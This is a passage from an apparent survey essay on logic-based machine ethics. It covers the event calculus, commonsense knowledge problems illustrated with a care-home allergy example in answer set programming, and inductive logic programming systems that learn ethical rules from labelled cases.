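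I think the first position is right about most single facts and the second is right about the collection. A person can state that a grate is clogged without taking a moral side. But choosing to include the grate in the program and not the ownership of the water requires a view about what could make the action wrong. Under negation as failure, omitting the ownership amounts to denying it.

This matters less for trolley problems than for new situations. Philosophers have argued about trolley problems for decades and named many features that might be relevant, so a modeller who included all of them could come close to a neutral description. A modeller has no such list for a situation that nobody has argued about yet.

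Hand-written predicates do have the advantage that critics can inspect them. Singh contrasts her system with Delphi, which learned to make moral judgements from a dataset of human decisions. An early version of Delphi output that the user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy. Singh argues that nobody could determine why, because the answer had no explicit theory behind it. With Isabelle, a reader can see from the printed proof that it did not use the definition of a lie. Similarly, someone who disagrees with the verdict on Sam and Lee can dispute only the condition `not friends(X,Y)`.

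A missing fact is harder to dispute than a stated one. A short vocabulary helps. The sluice program describes its whole world with an open sluice, a full ditch, a flood, a clogged grate and a dry cellar, so a reader can see in a few seconds that the programmer left out the owner of the water, but only if the reader thinks to look for one.

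## How much everyday knowledge would a realistic case need?

A realistic case would need far more facts than the sluice program contains. AI researchers have tried to write everyday knowledge in logic since the late 1950s, mostly for purposes other than machine ethics, and have named three difficulties they met. A robot carrying a tray of tea from a kitchen to a lounge would face all three.

The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. Carrying the tray doesn't switch off the lamp or empty the teapot. In classical logic someone has to write this down, and a program with 20 actions and 50 fluents could need close to 1,000 such lines. The event calculus replaces them with the law of inertia, so the programmer lists only what changes.

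The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. If a robot moves a tray with a cup on it, the cup moves too, even though nobody listed that among the effects of moving a tray. A natural rule is that each object is wherever the object under it is.

```
holds(at(X,P),T) :- on(X,Y), holds(at(Y,P),T).
```

After the move, the solver derives that the cup is in the lounge. It also derives by inertia that the cup is still in the kitchen, because nothing ended that fluent. A second rule removes the old location.

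```
clipped(at(X,P),T) :- on(X,Y), clipped(at(Y,P),T).
```

The two rules together cover any stack of objects on a tray. But someone had to think of both, and the first rule alone gave a strange result without any warning.

The qualification problem is that actions have endless exceptions. The robot can deliver the tea unless the lift is broken, the door is locked or the tray is stuck to the counter. With negation as failure, the solver assumes there are no obstacles except those the programmer has added, so the programmer can write "unless something prevents it" once and add obstacles later without changing the rule.

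The event calculus deals with the frame problem almost completely. For indirect effects and exceptions, it gives the programmer a convenient way to write down the knowledge, but the programmer still has to supply it.

A robot can break a faultless moral rule because it lacks everyday knowledge. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot that must never knock down a tower of soda cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. When the operator orders it to knock down someone else's red tower, it refuses. But when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives into the cans, because nobody wrote down that driving into a tower knocks it down.

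One more rule would fix that. But the red tower might stand behind another one, or beside one that could topple onto it, and every new ability, such as throwing, brings more cases. Briggs adds that a robot with all the necessary rules might spend so long working through the possible tricks that it would be useless. (He calls all of this the frame problem, in a broad sense that philosophers often use. In the narrower sense above, the falling tower is a ramification.)

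### An allergy that nobody mentioned

Suppose a helper robot in a care home is about to serve Ines a curry. The program below uses the event rules and the ethical rule from the sluice program, so it forbids an action that causes the loss of something good and permits everything else.

```
% domain axioms
effect(serve(P,D), neg(hungry(P)))  :- person(P), dish(D).
effect(serve(P,D), swallowed(P,S))  :- person(P), contains(D,S).

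% scenario facts
time(0..1).
person(ines).   dish(curry).
contains(curry,rice).   contains(curry,satay).
act(serve(ines,curry)).
performs(serve(ines,curry),0).
initially(hungry(ines)).   initially(well(ines)).

% value fact
good(well(P)) :- person(P).
```

Satay is a peanut sauce and Ines is allergic to peanuts, but the program contains neither fact. The solver finds no harmful event and derives `permissible(serve(ines,curry))`.

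A programmer who hears about the allergy might begin by recording it, then explain what an allergy does.

```
auto(react(P,S))                  :- allergic(P,S).
prec(swallowed(P,S), react(P,S))  :- allergic(P,S).
effect(react(P,S), neg(well(P)))  :- allergic(P,S).
```

The table adds the missing material one step at a time, with verdicts derived by hand.

| Added to the program | Verdict | What is still missing |
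|---|---|---|
| `allergic(ines,peanut)` | permissible | what an allergy does |
| the three rules about reactions | permissible | any mention of peanuts in the food |
| `contains(satay,peanut)` | permissible | a link from the sauce's ingredients to the dish |
| `contains(D,S) :- contains(D,X), contains(X,S)` | impermissible | nothing that this verdict needs |

Every addition was true and relevant, but the first three made no difference. A person would be least likely to think of the last rule, that a dish contains whatever its sauce contains, because nobody needs to be told it.

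The verdict depends on a chain of four additions, and if any one is missing, the program classifies the harmful act as permissible. If programmers remembered each addition 95% of the time, independently of the others, they would include all four about 81% of the time. If the chain had ten additions, they would include all of them about 60% of the time.

Other omissions make the program forbid a safe meal, for example if this kitchen makes its satay from sunflower seeds and nobody has recorded the exception. Ines can complain if the robot wrongly refuses to serve her a meal, but a wrong permission may go unnoticed until she has eaten the curry.

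Even the corrected program doesn't cover leaving her hungry. Its only action is serving the curry, so a robot that served nothing all week would do nothing impermissible under its rules.

### Forbidding by default

A more cautious program could permit a meal only if someone has recorded that the person tolerates each ingredient. The following rules replace the ethical rule.

```
unchecked(P,D)          :- person(P), contains(D,S), not tolerates(P,S).
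permissible(serve(P,D)) :- person(P), dish(D), not unchecked(P,D).
impermissible(A)        :- act(A), not permissible(A).
```

If the only record for Ines is `tolerates(ines,rice)`, the original program now forbids the curry, because it has no record that she tolerates satay. The programmer doesn't have to mention peanuts, allergies or reactions. But a new resident without any records can't have even plain rice, so the staff must enter a good deal of information before the first meal.

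The cautious version can also fail. If the programmer forgets `contains(curry,satay)` and lists only the rice, the program permits the curry because Ines tolerates every listed ingredient. It requires proof about each ingredient on the list but assumes that the list is complete. The programmer could also require a statement that someone has checked the list, which would help as long as people checked it before signing.

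So the last rule doesn't determine whether a program errs by being too permissive or too strict. Each `not` sets its own default for missing information, and one permissive default can undo a strict rule elsewhere.

The same thing happens in more elaborate systems. Olson adds an assumption to his Kantian logic that a maxim is impermissible unless one can prove it permissible. But under his test a missing background fact can produce a proof of permission, as it did for Karli's false promise, and the assumption then doesn't apply.

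Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require proof that an action's benefits exceed its harms by some margin, but their trolley simulations assign a value of −1 to a death and 0 to everything else. The sum would therefore be the same if the diverted trolley also crushed a bystander's legs.

### Cracking an egg

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulations give a first idea of how many formulae a case needs. They used 39 for the switch case and 38 for the push case, in a world with one trolley, two tracks and three people at risk.

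Researchers on common sense have also relied on small worlds, and some worry about it. Commonsense Reasoning's *Common Sense Problem Page*, which Leora Morgenstern maintains, collects harder problems because toy ones can hide the interesting difficulties. Its introduction calls formalizing the knowledge behind even simple problems "a huge undertaking".

One of the harder problems comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. A cook cracks a raw egg against a glass bowl, then pulls the halves of the shell apart so that the contents fall in. *The Egg Cracking Problem* (Chavez, 2001) presents it as part of a move away from toy problems, along with questions that most people can answer easily, such as what happens if the bowl is upside down or made of paper, or if the egg is hard-boiled.

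A first attempt in the notation used so far takes three lines.

```
effect(strike(E,B), cracked(E))       :- egg(E), bowl(B).
prec(cracked(E), part(E,B))           :- egg(E), bowl(B).
effect(part(E,B), in(contents(E),B))  :- egg(E), bowl(B).
```

Suppose the programmer writes one rule that striking an egg on a bowl cracks it, and another that parting the halves of a cracked egg puts its contents in the bowl. These rules give the right result for the original story but the wrong one for all three variants. Under them, the egg would run into an upside-down bowl, crack against a paper one and pour out even when hard-boiled. To correct these results, the programmer has to add rules about openings, liquids and hardness, which then make up most of the program.

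Davis (1998) argues in *The Naive Physics Perplex* that exploring variants is the best sign of understanding, since a narrow program can store or generate a limited class of answers. In his example, someone who understands tying a plant to a stake can also tell what would happen if the stake were far away or made of string.

Vladimir Lifschitz, Murray Shanahan and Morgenstern each published a formalization of egg cracking, a task that takes a cook a few seconds and puts nobody's rights at stake. Shanahan used the event calculus in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, where he complained that most logic-based research produced new logics with little effort to show how they could express common sense. Morgenstern's (2001) *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* takes up 52 journal pages and, as the title indicates, she regarded the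 result as only mid-sized.

Moral cases also draw on harder subjects. In a later survey, *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, Davis concludes that time is the only subject whose representation is nearly solved. Researchers have done considerable work on space, physics and everyday psychology, but little on biology or social institutions. A trolley case mostly requires knowledge of time, space and collisions. Ines's allergy belongs to biology, while promises, ownership and consent belong at least partly to social institutions.

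### Adding a sentence or rewriting a formula

If nobody can write down everything in advance, it matters how easily a programmer can add what is missing. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) calls a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can change the facts in it without starting over.

His test case is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A standard solution uses no facts about rivers, boats or people, and describes each situation by three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank. The search starts at 331, ends at 000 and has only 32 combinations to consider.

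McCarthy then varies the story. In one version, there is one oar on each bank, and two people need both oars to cross. In another, three missionaries can convert a lone cannibal. In a third, one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water. Each change takes one extra sentence in English, but the three numbers can't represent oars or a missionary who walks on water.

A richer logic helps only partly. One of McCarthy's own formulas allows a group to cross if it has one or two members. To let Jesus walk beside the boat, he changed the formula so that it counts the group without Jesus. The change works, but making it requires editing the formula and knowing how it was built, which McCarthy called "education by brain surgery". He wanted a formalism in which one could add a sentence instead. He listed about 20 variants of the puzzle and admitted that he didn't know how to write a formalization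 that could handle most of them.

By this standard the curry program does fairly well, since we corrected the verdict just by adding lines. The 2015 trolley program also needed only one new line for the looped track. But if Ines can tolerate a trace of peanut, the programmer has to rewrite every line that mentions `contains(D,S)`, because that predicate has no slot for an amount.

McCarthy also explains why readers of a puzzle can safely assume that anything it doesn't mention is false. If there were a bridge, the person telling the puzzle should have mentioned it. This is a good defence of negation as failure for trolley stories, whose writers chose the relevant facts. It doesn't apply in a kitchen, where a missing allergy record may only mean that nobody asked about allergies.

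### Mueller's stories and Cyc

Programmers would have less to add if they could start from a stock of ready-made axioms. Erik Mueller made some progress towards this with the event calculus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* lists his 2006 book as one of two book-length treatments of formalizing commonsense reasoning. Mueller also applied such axioms to short stories, including some about eating in restaurants, and his program could infer events and positions that the text left out. One set of axioms could serve many restaurant stories, which is much better than writing a new program for each. But the axioms described a typical visit, which doesn't include an allergic reaction.

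Cyc is the longest-running attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984, and over the following decades its staff assembled tens of millions of statements. They divided these into contexts so that an assumption could hold in one subject without holding in all of them.

A collection like this could supply the general links in the curry case, such as the fact that satay contains peanuts, but someone still has to find out from Ines or her doctor that she is allergic. Knowing the collection's size also doesn't help anyone find which link is missing. If a program permits actions by default, a missing link leads to the same verdict however large the program is.

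### Would a narrower task need fewer facts?

Thomas Powers raised the question of background knowledge for Kantian machines in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), before anyone had built such a machine. He considers a machine that tests maxims for consistency, and warns that the test may be vacuous because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. It would reject "I will keep the door open by keeping it shut" but pass "I will borrow money on a false promise", which becomes contradictory only when someone adds facts about lenders. He suggests strengthening the test with subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules.

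*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers 2011, reprinted from a 2006 article) compares three views of how Kant's test works. On the first, the machine deduces actions directly from facts. The second adds commonsense reasoning in a nonmonotonic logic, which can represent conditions that defeat a maxim, as Dyoub and colleagues explain. For example, I should return what I borrow, but not a knife whose owner now wants to attack someone with it. On the third view, the machine revises a whole system of maxims when it takes on a new one. The later programs for Kant's test support Powers's main point, since programmers had to write in the facts about trust and promising.

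Singh is more optimistic. She thinks Kantian ethics is easier to automate than rival theories, partly because it needs little data about the world, whereas a consequentialist has to evaluate the state of affairs that follows each action. She accepts that every application will need some background knowledge of its own.

A better argument for optimism is that many machines have narrow jobs. Suppose the care home's robot only hands out sealed meals with printed labels. European Union law requires food businesses to declare 14 allergens, so the staff would fill in 280 yes-or-no entries for 20 residents. The robot could withhold a meal whenever a relevant entry was blank. Nobody would need to write rules about what sauces contain, and a nurse could finish the table in an afternoon.

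This works because lawmakers have already decided which allergens matter, and manufacturers have to find out which ones each meal contains. Without this difficult work by others, a narrow task may still need a lot of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* notes that even reasoning systems with limited objectives can require large, complex bodies of information.

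The 280 entries are also not enough to decide whether the robot may serve the meal, because they cover only allergens. One resident may be fasting before an operation, and another may choke on solid food. The robot will serve them both unless someone adds those facts too.

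## Can the missing knowledge be learned from labelled cases?

Instead of writing rules for the meal robot, the care home could let it work them out from a record of past meals that staff had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a kind of machine learning that does this. A person supplies background knowledge B, labelled examples E and a description of the rules the learner may consider. The learner searches for rules H such that B and H together entail every positive example and none of the negative ones. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) calls these two requirements completeness and consistency.

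Suppose the staff have recorded four facts and labelled three meals.

```
% background knowledge B
contains(curry,peanut).   contains(soup,celery).
allergic(ines,peanut).    allergic(omar,celery).

% examples E
% positive: impermissible(serve(ines,curry))
% negative: impermissible(serve(ines,soup))
% negative: impermissible(serve(omar,curry))
```

A rule against serving Ines anything would wrongly forbid her soup, and a rule against serving curry would wrongly forbid Omar's meal. The following rule fits all three labels.

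```
impermissible(serve(P,D)) :- contains(D,S), allergic(P,S).
```

It also forbids serving Omar the soup, which nobody had labelled.

A rule that just named Ines and the curry would fit the labels equally well but be useless for other meals. Programmers exclude such rules with mode declarations, which list the predicates allowed in a rule's head (before the "if") and body (after it), and specify where the learner may use names instead of variables. Here the programmer would allow `impermissible` in the head, `contains` and `allergic` in the body, and no names.

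In this example the learner finds an ethical rule, so the labels are moral judgements. It could also learn a domain axiom, such as the effects of an allergy, from records of who fell ill after which meal. A predicate such as `allergic` would be the hardest thing to learn if nobody had supplied it. Most work on ILP in machine ethics has tried to learn ethical rules.

### Six replies from a chatbot

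*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) proposes a way for a customer-service chatbot to learn what its company's code of ethics requires. Such codes require honesty but don't specify which replies are dishonest, and Dyoub and colleagues thought experts could never write rules for every situation. Instead, a trainer enters questions and replies, labels each reply, and provides the facts about it. The learning system, ILED, processes these examples in batches called windows and revises its rules as it goes. The published example has six windows with one reply each.

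| Reply | Facts recorded about it | Label | What the rules forbid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The product is a healthy way to lose weight | no supporting evidence | unethical | every reply |
| 2. `xxx` | supporting evidence | not unethical | replies without evidence |
| 3. Without our product you become fat | exploits emotions, spreads a false belief | unethical | the same as before |
| 4. `www` | exploits emotions, spreads no false belief | not unethical | replies without evidence, and replies that spread a false belief |
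| 5. `rrr` | does neither | not unethical | the same as before |
| 6. `sss` | exploits emotions, spreads a false belief | unethical | replies without evidence, and replies that both spread a false belief and exploit emotions |

ILED starts with the most general rule and adds conditions when an example requires them. After the first reply, its rule forbids every reply. The second reply is acceptable, so ILED adds a condition that makes the rule forbid a reply only when evidence is missing.

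The mode declarations allow three predicates in the body of a rule: `not_supportEvidence`, `spreadFalseBelief` and `exploitEmotions`. A rule can use any combination of them, which gives 2³ = 8 possible bodies. The learner can also return several rules, but many sets of rules are equivalent, so there are only 20 different ways to sort replies, including forbidding all of them and forbidding none.

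We can work out by hand that only two of the 20 fit the labels. Reply 1's only recorded feature is missing evidence, so there must be a rule against that. Reply 4 shows that exploiting emotions is not enough to make a reply unethical. Replies 3 and 6 require a rule about false beliefs, but the labels don't determine whether a false belief is enough or whether the reply must also exploit emotions. ILED had the shorter rule after reply 4 and switched to the longer one after reply 6, although the shorter rule already forbade reply 6.

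The choice of rule matters when a seller calmly tells a customer that other skin creams contain chemicals. The claim is true and easy to support, but it misleads the customer into thinking the seller's cream contains none. The shorter rule forbids this reply, while the longer one permits it. Dyoub and colleagues introduce the example by saying that spreading a false belief about a product is unethical, so they presumably wanted the shorter rule.

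The third row has another problem, which makes the printed table inconsistent however we read the rule. The only rule at that point forbids replies without evidence, but the trainer recorded nothing about evidence for reply 3. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover reply 3, so ILED should have revised the rule. If we assume that evidence is missing whenever nobody has recorded any, the rule covers reply 3 but also forbids replies 4 and 5, which the trainer had labelled acceptable.

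Before any learning began, someone had decided that "Without our product you become fat" exploits emotions and spreads a false belief. That judgement took more moral understanding than choosing among 20 ways of combining such descriptions. Dyoub and colleagues describe their data as a small set of examples, but they don't report the number of examples or an accuracy figure.

### Slogans, certificates and insulin

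In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, another paper from 2019, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi had used an older learner called XHAIL. It first assumes the conclusions it has to explain, here that certain replies are unethical. For each conclusion, it then collects every permitted fact that is true of the reply and combines them into a very specific rule. Finally, it deletes as many conditions from the rules as it can without misclassifying an example.

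In the main example, a salesperson praises a product as environmentally friendly when this has nothing to do with the customer's question. The trainer labelled five replies. The three unethical ones all used a sensitive slogan and were irrelevant, while the two acceptable ones were relevant and used no such slogan. XHAIL learned in 1.671 seconds that a reply is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and is irrelevant.

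Either condition alone would have sorted these five replies, so XHAIL, which favours short rules, should have deleted one of the conditions. The three possible rules give different results in new cases. If a customer asks about a detergent's effect on rivers, a rule against all sensitive slogans forbids an honest answer that the detergent is environmentally friendly. A rule against all irrelevance forbids a remark about the weather. The rule with both conditions seems the most sensible, but the five labels don't support it over the other two.

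XHAIL also learned a rule about confidentiality. Under the rule as printed, it is unethical to tell a client about that same client when some client lacks permission to hear the information. The head uses one variable twice where it should use two different variables, probably because of a misprint. Anyone can find the mistake by reading the rule, and Dyoub and colleagues often claim this readability as an advantage of ILP over statistical learning.

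In *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020) used ILED again to learn the rule that a health claim needs a verified certificate. They had written the same rule by hand earlier in the paper.

```
unethical(A) :- answer(A), claim(A), not verifiedcertificate(A).
```

ILED learned a rule with the same conditions from five labelled replies, so the method can recover a known rule. But the replies were classified only by whether they made a claim and whether they had a certificate. That allows four kinds of reply, and the trainer had labelled all four. The learned rule summarizes the labels neatly, but there was no unlabelled kind of reply to test it on.

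In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), a robot called Hal learns from a human teacher. A resident, Carla, asks Hal to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. From six labelled cases, XHAIL learned that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless the program contains a record that the person is not diabetic. The teacher had labelled the cases without a record as unethical, so Hal learned to be cautious when information is missing. In the earlier examples, programmers had written this useful caution by hand.

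The mode declarations for this case allow only one feature in the body of a rule, whether the person is recorded as not diabetic. They have no predicate for Dave's consent or Carla's need. If Dave is not diabetic and refuses to give up the insulin, the learned rule doesn't forbid Hal from taking it.

Hal's second rule forbids helping residents to go out when they have COVID-19. Dyoub and colleagues imagine Hal refusing to help Sara go to the gym because she tested positive two days ago. But the learned rule applies only if she is positive at the moment she goes out, so Hal needs a domain axiom saying that an infection lasts. The law of inertia would provide one, but it conflicts with the training data. One person in the data is recorded as positive at moment 2, when the teacher labelled going out as unethical, but the teacher labelled it as acceptable at moment 3. If the infection persists,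 the two moments have the same description but different labels, so no rule with the permitted predicates can fit both. Someone would have to add a recovery or correct the label.

Dyoub and colleagues say they have too few training examples and plan to collect many more scenarios. None of the papers on these experiments reports accuracy on cases the learner had not seen. Most recently, Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues (2026) proposed a modular framework for deriving ethical rules from experience in *Towards practical ethics for AI*, and illustrated it with a couple of medical case studies.

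### Learning which action is preferable

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had used ILP for ethics much earlier. In 2005, they and Chris Armen built MedEthEx for one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores how far each action satisfies or violates several duties, on a scale from −2 to 2, and says which action is preferable. The system then learns a relation `supersedes(A1,A2)`, which holds when action A1 is ethically preferable to A2.

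The relevant duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. In the Andersons' English version of the learned principle, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. The program learned this principle from four training cases. The Andersons had not written it in advance, and it is substantive enough for a doctor to disagree with.

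A one-point change in a score can reverse the verdict. Suppose a patient refuses a drug partly out of an irrational fear, and going without it would cause no harm but would lose some benefit. If the ethicist scores accepting the refusal as −1 for doing good, the health worker should accept it, but if the score is −2, the health worker should challenge it. An ILP system can learn the threshold between these verdicts, but a person still has to assign the scores that put a case above or below it.

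Dyoub and colleagues describe the scores from −2 to 2 as measuring how far an action satisfies a duty, yet they doubt that anyone can grade the importance of duties on this scale. Nobody has to, because the learner infers how important each duty is from the preferred actions. It seems easier to judge that a treatment would do much good than to say how much doing good matters in general. Still, two ethicists could easily disagree about whether to score a loss as −1 or −2.

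GenEth, which the Andersons presented in 2014, reduces what people must decide at the start. An ethicist enters cases in a dialogue with the system and can add ethically relevant features along the way. If two cases have the same scores but the ethicist prefers a different action in each, no principle can fit both. GenEth reports the contradiction, and the ethicist must change a judgement, use a finer scale or add a feature that distinguishes the cases.

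Contradictory labels can reveal that a relevant fact is missing, whereas the hand-written programs gave no such warning. Suppose the care home's records cover only allergens, and the staff label the same meal acceptable for one resident and unacceptable for another who is about to have an operation. If neither resident has any allergies, the learner receives two identical descriptions with different labels, and the staff can tell that their records lack something relevant. They still have to work out that the missing fact is the need to fast before the operation, and they get no warning if nobody labels such a case.

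The Andersons tested GenEth's principles against the judgement of ethicists, in what they called an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains, one for each principle. Their answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or about 85%. Some of the questions repeated training cases, so the test measures memory as well as generalization. It is still much stronger evidence than the customer-service experiments, because it compares the system's answers with those of people who had not trained it.

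### Learning what floods a cellar

When a program learns domain axioms, the labels can be observations instead of moral judgements. For example, the sluice keeper might write down what happened on three evenings.

| Evening | Sluice | Grate | Cellar afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | clogged | wet |
| 2 | open | clear | dry |
| 3 | closed | clogged | dry |

If a rule can use only the sluice and the grate as conditions, the only one that fits is that the cellar floods when the sluice is open and the grate is clogged. The keeper only had to look into the cellar each evening, without judging whether flooding it was wrong.

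Learning event calculus rules is harder than this example suggests. The keeper sees that the cellar is wet, but the rules describe which event made it wet and when. If the water arrives an hour after the sluice opens, the learner has to infer a flood that nobody saw. XHAIL can do this because its first step is to assume facts that would explain the examples. But it processes all the examples at once and starts again whenever someone adds more, so it is poorly suited to long records.

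Nikos Katzouris, Alexander Artikis and Georgios Paliouras developed ILED in 2015 to learn such rules incrementally, and tested it on data about human activity and city transport. One standard dataset consists of 28 surveillance videos labelled with what each person is doing, such as walking or running, and when two people are meeting, moving together or fighting. A learner can use these labels to find rules for when a meeting starts and ends. OLED, a later system from the same group, goes through the data only once, uses a statistical bound to determine when there are enough examples to change a rule, and can tolerate some wrong labels.

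Labelled videos are a better source of domain axioms than one programmer's memory, because mistakes in the rules lead to wrong answers on the videos. People still supplied the descriptions `walking` and `running`, but these are much less contentious than `exploitEmotions`.

For many moral cases, though, collecting the observations would be harmful. The meal robot could learn what peanuts do to Ines from a record of her reacting to them, but someone should have stopped the meal that produced that record. An ethics teacher can label imaginary cases, but learning from observation requires real cases or a simulation, and a simulation needs its own domain axioms.

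### Rules from Italian court judgments

Courts produce large numbers of labelled cases. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) encoded parts of the Italian Criminal Code by hand as an answer set program, then used a learner called ILASP to find further rules in past judgments. ILASP learns answer set programs, so it can handle negation as failure and programs with several answer sets. A positive example must hold in at least one answer set, and a negative example must hold in none. These conditions correspond to brave and cautious reasoning, respectively.

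Most groups of crimes had about 22 encoded judgments, and the largest had 70. In one case, the learner inferred that slapping someone counts as damaging them.

```
damage(R,V) :- slap(R,V), agent(R), agent(V), R != V.
```

The programmer tells ILASP which rules it may consider, either by writing mode declarations from which it generates candidates or by listing complete rules for it to choose from. The paper's example of the second method is the slapping rule itself. If a person has already written the rule, the learner only confirms that it fits the judgments.

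Dovier and colleagues used both methods for the crimes of beating and personal injury.

| How ILASP got its candidates | Number of candidate rules | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| people listed them | 21 | 0.24 seconds |
| mode declarations | 93,996 | 549.58 seconds |

For some other groups of crimes, mode declarations would have generated more candidates than the computer's memory could hold, because criminal law uses many specific predicates. People therefore have to help the learner most where the subject has the richest vocabulary, which is probably true of ethics too. Dovier and colleagues report how long learning took but not how well the rules predict new judgments, and they acknowledge that encoding the law by hand can become a bottleneck.

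The program also marks every conclusion that depends on a learned rule, because in Italian law the legal code is binding but earlier judgments are only suggestions. An ethics program could do the same, so that users could see whether a conclusion depends on a principle someone has defended or on a pattern in past decisions.

Related methods can learn other parts of a program. ILASP can learn preferences between answer sets from examples of which one is better, much as MedEthEx learned which action is preferable. FastLAS, a faster system, lets the programmer choose how to score candidate rules instead of always preferring short ones. For the chatbot, the programmer could make the moral choice to give better scores to rules that forbid more, and the learned rules would then forbid the calm but misleading reply about skin creams.

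### Inventing a predicate

Some learners can also invent predicates. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) gives the example of learning to define even numbers when the background knowledge contains only zero and the successor relation. The learner invents `succ2`, which links each number to the one two steps later. It can then define the even numbers as zero and any number two steps after an even number.

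```
succ2(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y).
even(X)    :- zero(X).
even(Y)    :- even(X), succ2(X,Y).
```

Invented predicates are useful in ethics for representing exceptions. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the FOLD family of learners, which learn default rules with exceptions from small datasets. If a teacher labelled Dancy's three cases of causing pain, such a learner could find these rules.

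```
wrong(A) :- causes_pain(A), not ab1(A).
ab1(A)   :- legal_punishment(A), not ab2(A).
ab2(A)   :- unjust_conviction(A).
```

This program is equivalent to the earlier hand-written one, apart from the invented names `ab1` and `ab2`, but here the learner adds the exceptions. A person might then rename `ab1` as `excused`, though the learner has no information about excuses beyond the rule.

The learner defines an invented predicate such as `ab1` in terms of predicates it already has, so `ab1` can't distinguish two cases with the same recorded facts unless the rules may refer to cases by name. For example, if nobody records whether convictions are just, no invented predicate can distinguish a just punishment from an unjust one.

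### How many cases are enough?

Supporters of ILP in ethics often stress that it needs few examples, but a bad set of rules can easily fit six examples. If a set of rules misjudges at least a tenth of all cases, the chance that it judges m randomly chosen cases correctly is at most 0.9^m, which is about 53% for six cases.

The chatbot's learner chooses among 20 ways of sorting replies. The chance that any bad one fits all m cases is at most 20 × 0.9^m, which falls below 5% at 57 cases. A learner choosing one rule from 93,996 candidates, as many as ILASP considered, would need 138 cases to meet the same 5% limit. That is less than two and a half times as many cases for almost 5,000 times as many candidates. A care home or a company could label 138 cases in a few days.

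A good teacher can use fewer cases by choosing informative ones, as the trainer did with the four kinds of health claim. But the teacher will tend to choose cases they have already thought about, and the guarantee covers only cases drawn in the same way as the training set.

The calculation also assumes the labels are correct. Dovier and colleagues found that one Italian court had classed neck pain as an illness and another as mere pain. The classification affects whether a defendant is guilty of causing personal injury. Their program reports the contradiction to the user. More judgments could show which classification is more common, but not whether it is correct.

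Within these limits, learning a rule from cases is clearly better than guessing it. People can often judge a case even when they can't state the principle behind their judgement, and the learner turns their judgements into a rule that others can read and test. If the staff had written an allergy rule from memory, they might never have checked it against Omar's soup.

The calculation also assumes that at least one of the candidate rules is correct, which depends on the predicates people have supplied. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* presents a pretrained model that can find rules in new domains without retraining, which makes the search easier. But its input is still a table of true-or-false features someone has chosen, and labelling more cases can't add a missing feature.

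## Can a language model write the facts?

A rule learner depends on features that people have supplied, but a large language model might be able to supply them instead. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text. Almost any of them can list the ingredients of satay, which the programmer forgot to include in the curry program. But "writing the facts" covers three jobs, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

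A test story might read, "Marek parked his van across Dana's driveway and went to see a film. Before he came back, Dana went into labour."

```
% translating the story
act(park(marek,driveway)).
performs(park(marek,driveway), 0).
owner(driveway, dana).
holds(in_labour(dana), 1).

% supplying what the story omits
effect(park(P,W), blocked(W))      :- act(park(P,W)).
auto(stranded(P))                  :- owner(W,P).
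prec(blocked(W), stranded(P))      :- owner(W,P).
prec(in_labour(P), stranded(P))    :- owner(W,P).
effect(stranded(P), neg(safe(P)))  :- owner(W,P).

% completing the theory
time(0..1).
good(safe(P)) :- owner(W,P).
% ... the event rules and the ethical rule of the sluice program
```

Translation turns what the story states into facts. Supplying common sense adds what a listener would assume, such as that a van across a driveway blocks it. Writing the whole theory means choosing the predicates and producing everything in the listing, including the ethical rule.

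With all three parts in place, Dana is stranded at moment 1 and no longer safe. Marek's parking caused this, so the solver derives that the parking was impermissible. Without the middle part, nothing bad happens in the program and the parking is permissible.

Each job also involves debatable choices. The translation leaves out the film, although it might matter that nobody could reach Marek. The middle part assumes that Dana can't call an ambulance. And the theory has no predicate for what Marek knew, so it forbids the parking whether or not he knew Dana was pregnant.

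### From single sentences to whole theories

Early systems used the language model only for translation. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, had GPT-3 turn sentences into ASP facts after seeing a few examples, while people wrote the commonsense rules for each kind of task. Rajasekharan and colleagues divided the work in much the same way that year.

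bAbI, a standard test for such systems, has 20 tasks with short simulated stories and questions such as "Where is Daniel?" The hand-written rules of Yang and colleagues produced the right answer every time on the 17 tasks that later work used for comparison.

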